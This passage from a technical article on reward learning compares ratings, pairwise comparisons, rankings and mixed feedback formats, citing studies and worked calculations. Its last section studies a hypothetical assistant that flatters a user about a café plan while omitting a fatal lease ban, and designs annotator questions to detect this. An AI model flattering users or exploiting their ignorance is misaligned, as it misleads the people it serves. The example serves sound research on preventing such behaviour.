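In another test, annotators rated both responses in a pair shown side by side. The preferences implied by these ratings conflicted with those from separate ratings in 58 percent of 500 comparisons. Both sets of ratings used the same scale, so seeing the other response may have changed people's standards. This test also has no figure for how often repeated ratings in the same format conflict. Still, it suggests that merging ratings from two interfaces needs as much care as merging ratings with comparisons.

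The format can also affect which trained model looks better. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on GPT-3.5's ratings and another on its comparisons, then used each to pick the best of 64 responses to 553 new prompts. People judged the chosen responses against those of an older OpenAI model.

| Reward model trained on | Gain in win rate, judged by comparisons | Gain in win rate, judged by ratings |
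|---|---|---|
| Ratings | 5.3 points | 5.0 points |
| Comparisons | 11.2 points | 4.3 points |

The gains are relative to picking one of the 64 responses at random. Each win rate has a margin of error of up to about 4 points, so the two models are effectively tied when people judge by ratings. An engineer who trained on comparisons and tested only with comparisons would have seen a large advantage that did not appear in the ratings.

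### Separate scores and direct comparisons by model judges

Model judges can lose a lot of information when they score responses separately. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) had GPT-5 score four responses to each of 5,000 prompts from 0 to 100. GPT-5 used only about 20 different scores, and 67 percent of pairs tied. Picking the highest-scoring response, with ties broken at random, achieved only 21 percent of the possible improvement over a random choice.

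The overall correlation between the scores and the reference labels was 0.47, but most of the variation in both was between prompts, which doesn't help anyone choose among responses to one prompt. Within prompts, the correlation was 0.27.

Landesberg then had GPT-5 compare responses directly on 7,000 pairs. Ties fell from 60 to 4 percent, and the share of the possible improvement rose from 21 to 61 percent. Where the scores had tied but the reference labels favoured one response, the direct comparisons were 78.5 percent accurate, so GPT-5 could often tell the responses apart even when it gave them the same score. The 7,000 pairs included 500 very easy ones, which made the results look somewhat better.

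Direct comparison is not always worth the extra judgments. Four responses require four separate scores but six pairwise comparisons. In a stricter test that accounted for token use, comparing every pair of four responses did worse than scoring each one separately, both for GPT-4.1-mini and in a pilot with GPT-5. Changing the judge can also matter more than changing the format. On a sample of 500 prompts, separate scores from the newer GPT-5.2 achieved 69 percent of the possible improvement.

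A better judge may still benefit from comparisons. *Ordinal Credit Assignment* (Yu, 2026) found that language models were 7 to 10 points more accurate when comparing outcomes than when scoring them, and the gap was larger for the stronger judge. But comparisons were unreliable when the outcomes were nearly equal. In a simulated landing task, the judge's accuracy was close to chance when it compared the similar failures common early in training. Policies trained on its comparisons landed much less often than those trained on error-free ones.

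Ranking several responses together may also give steadier rewards than scoring them separately. Jia, Zhang and Jiang (2026), in *Prioritizing the Best*, had a model judge evaluate eight responses to each of 500 prompts four times. Across the four runs, the variance of a response's reward averaged 0.026 with separate scoring and 0.016 with joint ranking. Some of this reduction may be an artefact of the ranking method, which compares only responses with correct answers and always adds zero for the rest. A steady reward is also not necessarily informative, since a judge that always declared a tie would have zero variance.

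### When one reward does not fit every format

Many methods for learning rewards rely on combining feedback formats. An engineer can estimate a penalty for repetition by comparing single responses with each other and then sets with each other, or recover a mixture of tastes from choices among two, three and four responses. The proofs behind these methods assume that the same reward, or the same mixture of rewards, produces the answers in every format. If it doesn't, the guarantees no longer apply, and more data only makes the engineer more confident in the wrong reward.

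Suppose people prefer response A to response B in 60 percent of direct comparisons, but when they see one response at a time, 50 percent give A a thumbs-up and 60 percent give B one. An engineer fits a single reward to both kinds of feedback, using the Bradley–Terry formula for the comparisons and treating each thumbs-up as a win against a fixed threshold.

| Data collected | Fitted reward gap |
|---|---|
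| Comparisons only | A ahead by 0.41 |
| One rating of each response per comparison | A ahead by 0.13 |
| Four ratings of each response per comparison | B ahead by 0.13 |
| Ratings only | B ahead by 0.41 |

In this example, the mix of data the engineer bought determines which response gets the higher reward. Checking the model's predictions separately for each format would reveal the problem. When the data include one rating of each response for every comparison, the model predicts that A wins 53 percent of comparisons, but A wins 60 percent.

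A pilot can measure how much the format changes people's answers. The same people judge some pairs once in each format and other pairs twice in one format, with the same delay between answers. Any extra disagreement across formats is then due to the change of format. If people disagree with themselves on 25 percent of pairs within one format and 35 percent across formats, about 330 pairs in each condition give an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the 5 percent significance level.

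Ties need separate treatment in this pilot because two formats can have different tie rates even if they reflect the same reward. If opposite winners are also more common across formats, it is safer to fit a separate reward for each format. The engineer can then use the reward that best matches the system's decision. A reward fit to comparisons suits a system that selects from several drafts, while one fit to separate judgments suits a system that decides whether a single draft is acceptable.

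### Combining ratings with comparisons

Fageot, Grossglauser and colleagues (2026), in *The Benefits of Diversity*, introduce a model called SCoRa, which learns one set of scores from both formats. It treats a rating as a comparison with an imaginary item whose score is t. Comparisons follow the Bradley–Terry model. For thumbs-up ratings, leaving aside a constant that sets the scale, the formula is

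P(thumbs-up for A) = σ(r(A) − t).

The model learns t from the data. Like Rho and Lee's reject option, this fixes the level of the scores.

The researchers simulated ratings and comparisons of 100 items. When the two formats cost the same and the simulation chose pairs at random, mixing them gave no advantage, and comparisons alone were slightly better. Mixing helped under a different set of assumptions:

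- Comparisons cost three or eight times as much as ratings.
- A few items were far better than the rest, and the accuracy measure gave most weight to the best items.
- The ratings came first, and the simulation used them to concentrate comparisons on promising items.

In the most favourable case, a weighted correlation with the true scores rose from about 0.6 with either format alone to over 0.9 with both. The split made little difference as long as each format got at least 10 percent of the budget. But that budget was enough for 1,000 ratings per item. The comparisons-only plan chose pairs at random because it had no ratings to guide it, so some of the gain may come from choosing better pairs rather than from mixing formats.

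Goldberger and Rudi (2026), in *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators*, separate these two effects by choosing questions adaptively in every plan. Their task is to select the best few of 10 to 160 items, with a budget of four ratings per item. In their main simulations, ratings are 75 percent accurate and comparisons are 85 percent accurate. They measure the shortfall, which is how much less value the chosen items have than the true best ones.

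With ratings alone, the shortfall was 1.34 to 15.9 times as large as with the adaptive mixture. Comparisons alone did about as well as the mixture when a comparison cost as much as two ratings. When a comparison cost as much as three ratings, the shortfall increased by 57 to 167 percent with comparisons alone and by 43 to 88 percent with the mixture. Ratings are therefore most useful when comparisons are expensive. When Bansal and colleagues collected feedback from GPT-3.5, comparisons cost about 2.1 times as much as ratings, even though the researchers ran each comparison in both orders. At that price, ratings might add little to a search for the best responses.

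A simple schedule gets most of the benefit of a fully adaptive mixture of ratings and comparisons. Using the first half of the budget for ratings and the second half for comparisons was worse than the adaptive mixture in 22 of 24 set-ups, but by no more than 29 percent. In both plans, the algorithm chose which items to judge. It works best when engineers can update the plan often. Compared with choosing one question at a time, dividing the budget into 32 rounds increased the shortfall by 5 to 8 percent, and dividing it into four rounds increased it by 31 to 145 percent.

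The method also needs a reasonable estimate of annotators' accuracy. When the algorithm used incorrect figures for ratings that were 85 percent accurate and comparisons that were 90 percent accurate, the shortfall in two larger set-ups was 41 and 74 percent higher than with the correct figures. The algorithm became confident too early that certain items were good, so it neglected the others. Both this study and the SCoRa experiments generated all their answers from one set of true scores, so neither shows what happens when people's ratings and comparisons conflict.

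Some mixtures use each format for a different purpose. Jia and colleagues use a program to check whether each answer is correct, then have a judge rank only the correct responses by the quality of their reasoning. Suppose four responses are correct, and the judge ranks one first, two tied for second and one last. Their rewards are 1.5, 1, 1 and 0.5, while any incorrect response gets 0. The program's labels set the overall level of reward and the ranking orders the correct responses, so even the worst correct response gets a higher reward than any incorrect one.

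A model trained to answer questions about images gave answers that were both correct and consistent with its reasoning 47.4 percent of the time when training rewarded only correct answers, 52.3 percent with separate scores for reasoning, and 54.7 percent with joint ranking. Three other ways of turning ranks into rewards also did better than separate scores.

A slider collects the direction and strength of a preference in one answer. In Wilde, Bıyık and colleagues' *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback* (2021), a person moves a slider between two robot trajectories to show how much they prefer one. The model treats the slider's position as proportional to the reward gap until the slider reaches the end of the scale. If people use the slider this way without mistakes, their answers narrow down the reward at least as much as ordinary choices between the same trajectories. But people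 may reach the end of the scale at different reward gaps, so the model has to estimate that gap for each person.

Adding more formats doesn't guarantee a better reward. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* simulated six kinds of feedback in ten environments, including walking robots and driving tasks:

- ratings of trajectories
- comparisons of trajectories
- demonstrations of good behaviour
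- corrections to imperfect behaviour
- scores for clusters of similar situations and actions
- comparisons between those clusters

The researchers trained a separate reward model on each of six kinds of feedback and averaged the models' predictions. For one simulated robot, HalfCheetah, the average worked as well as the best single kind of feedback. For another, Walker2d, it was no better than a typical single kind, and sometimes worse. Feedback formats can therefore combine badly even when they all come from the same true reward, as these did. The correlation between a learned reward and the true one was also a poor predictor of how well an agent trained on the learned reward would perform.

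### Testing a plan against two possible worlds

Before paying for data, an engineer can check whether the planned questions could change the training decision. In the earlier choice between a safe action and a gamble, error-free comparisons of outcomes gave the same answers whichever action was better on average. An engineer could have discovered this in advance by working out the answers in each case.

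The check has five steps:

1. Describe two plausible worlds that call for different training. State what people want, what they know and how often they make mistakes, using numbers.
2. For each planned question, calculate the probability of each answer in both worlds. If the probabilities are the same for every question, including how one person's answers go together, the plan can't distinguish the worlds.
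3. Look for a question with different answers in the two worlds. Try other responses first, then another format, and then giving people more information. Choose the question with the lowest total cost.
4. Check that the training method would use the answer.
5. Look for a third world that gives the same answers as one of the first two but calls for different training. If there is one, go back to step 2.

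For a yes-or-no question, suppose the probability of "yes" is p in one world and q in the other. The number of independent answers needed to tell them apart, with a 5 percent chance of error either way, is roughly

2.7 × [√(p(1 − p)) + √(q(1 − q))]² / (p − q)².

If p is 60 percent and q is 55 percent, this comes to about 1,050 answers. The formula slightly underestimates small results, so an exact binomial calculation is better for short tests.

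Step 4 matters because some training methods discard the information that a better question provides. In an experiment by Yu, one action always earned 0, while another earned 1 with 90 percent probability and lost 20 otherwise, for an average of −1.1. A version of GRPO chose the second action in all 20 runs even though it received the true rewards. This version divides each reward by the spread within its group, which weakens the effect of rare large losses.

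Parts of this check can be automated. Wilde and colleagues describe a method that looks for two plausible rewards where optimizing the wrong one would give a much worse result, then has the person compare the best trajectory under each. A more common method picks the question expected to reduce uncertainty most, but this can waste money. For example, Goldberger and Rudi point out that ratings reveal the average quality of all the items, which doesn't help in choosing the best few. Both methods also search within one family of rewards, so they can't detect that annotators lack some important fact.

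### An assistant that may flatter users

A user asks an assistant what it thinks of a plan to open a café. The plan mentions that the lease bans food sales. The engineer added this ban to an otherwise sound plan, so there is no doubt about the flaw. The assistant drafts three responses:

- The gushing response calls the plan brilliant and doesn't mention the ban.
- The mild response calls the plan promising and doesn't mention the ban.
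- The candid response says that the ban makes the plan unworkable.

Suppose 60 percent of annotators prefer the gushing response to the candid one. This figure and the others in the example are assumptions, chosen to show how the check works. Two worlds could produce the vote:

- **Taste:** everyone understands that the ban is fatal to the plan. Even so, 60 percent want encouragement and rank the responses gushing, mild, candid. The other 40 percent want the truth and rank them in the opposite order.
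- **Mistake:** everyone wants to hear about fatal problems, but 60 percent think the ban is a formality. They rank the responses gushing, mild, candid. The other 40 percent understand the ban and rank them in the opposite order.

In the taste world, the developer has to decide whether to give people the encouragement they want. In the mistake world, training on these votes would teach the assistant to take advantage of what people don't know, and the candid response should get the highest reward.

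In both worlds, pairwise comparisons favor the gushing response over the mild one, the mild one over the candid one, and the gushing one over the candid one, each by 60–40. Asking people twice or adding a "neither" button doesn't help tell the worlds apart, because everyone has a firm preference in both. Separate ratings and sliders don't help either if people in the two worlds feel equally strongly.

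**Rankings.** In both worlds, 60 percent of people give one ranking and 40 percent give its reverse. Longer rankings don't help if people who misunderstand the ban rank every response the same way as people who want encouragement. Rankings can separate groups with different preferences, but here the difference is in the reasons for those preferences.

**Set flags.** The engineer shows the gushing and mild responses together and asks whether either leaves out a problem that would make the plan fail. The engineer must leave out the candid response because it would give the answer away. Suppose 90 percent of people who understand the ban say yes, as do 10 percent of the others. The share of flags is then 90 percent in the taste world and 42 percent (0.4 × 90 + 0.6 × 10) in the mistake world. Eleven people are enough to tell the worlds apart, with eight or more flags indicating the taste world.

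A paired-prompt test can show that the assistant is flattering the user, if it praises the plan equally with and without the ban. But the assistant flatters the user in both worlds, so this result doesn't distinguish them.

**Groupings.** The original three responses won't work here because people in either world would probably group the two that praise the plan. The engineer can replace the mild response with a warm one that praises the menu but says the ban is fatal, then ask people to pick the two most similar responses. They might group the warm and candid responses because both mention the ban, or the warm and gushing ones because of their tone. Suppose 80 percent of people who understand the ban group the two responses that mention it, and 30 percent of those who don't understand it do the same. Then 80 percent of people overall would choose that pair in the taste world and 50 percent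 in the mistake world, so the test needs about 28 people. Groupings are also less reliable than flags because someone who understands the ban may still sort by tone.

**The same pair with more information.** The engineer shows new annotators the same gushing and candid responses, with a note that the landlord has confirmed the ban is final. In the taste world, 60 percent still choose the gushing response, while in the mistake world perhaps 5 percent do, through carelessness. Six annotators are enough to distinguish the two worlds, and two or more votes for the gushing response point to taste.

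| Question | Answer | Taste | Mistake | People needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pair | Gushing beats candid | 60% | 60% | No number is enough |
| Ranking | Gushing, mild, candid | 60% | 60% | No number is enough |
| Set flag | Something fatal is missing | 90% | 42% | 11 |
| Grouping | The two that mention the ban | 80% | 50% | 28 |
| Pair with a note | Gushing beats candid | 60% | 5% | 6 |

The pair with a note costs the least of the questions that work, unless reading the note makes each answer cost nearly twice as much as a flag. It also passes step 5. In a hypothetical third world, 60 percent of people think the ban is a formality but would want encouragement even if they knew the truth. Flags would give 42 percent, as in the mistake world, although people's informed preferences are the same as in the taste world. With the note, 60 percent would choose the gushing response, which indicates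 the right training.

The note could also influence people by hinting at the answer the researchers want. To check, the engineer can show other annotators a true but unimportant note, such as one about the colour of the café's walls. Their votes should stay near 60 percent. A large fall would suggest that people are reacting to the presence of a note rather than to its content.

Six answers can distinguish these two possibilities for one plan, but the truth may lie in between, and people may understand some flaws better than others. If about 30 percent of informed annotators choose the gushing response, the engineer needs around 320 answers to estimate that share to within 5 percentage points. It is best to collect each answer on a different plan. The engineer should also put some of these questions to people who wrote the plans, because someone judging a stranger's café plan may value candour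 more than the person who hopes to open the café.
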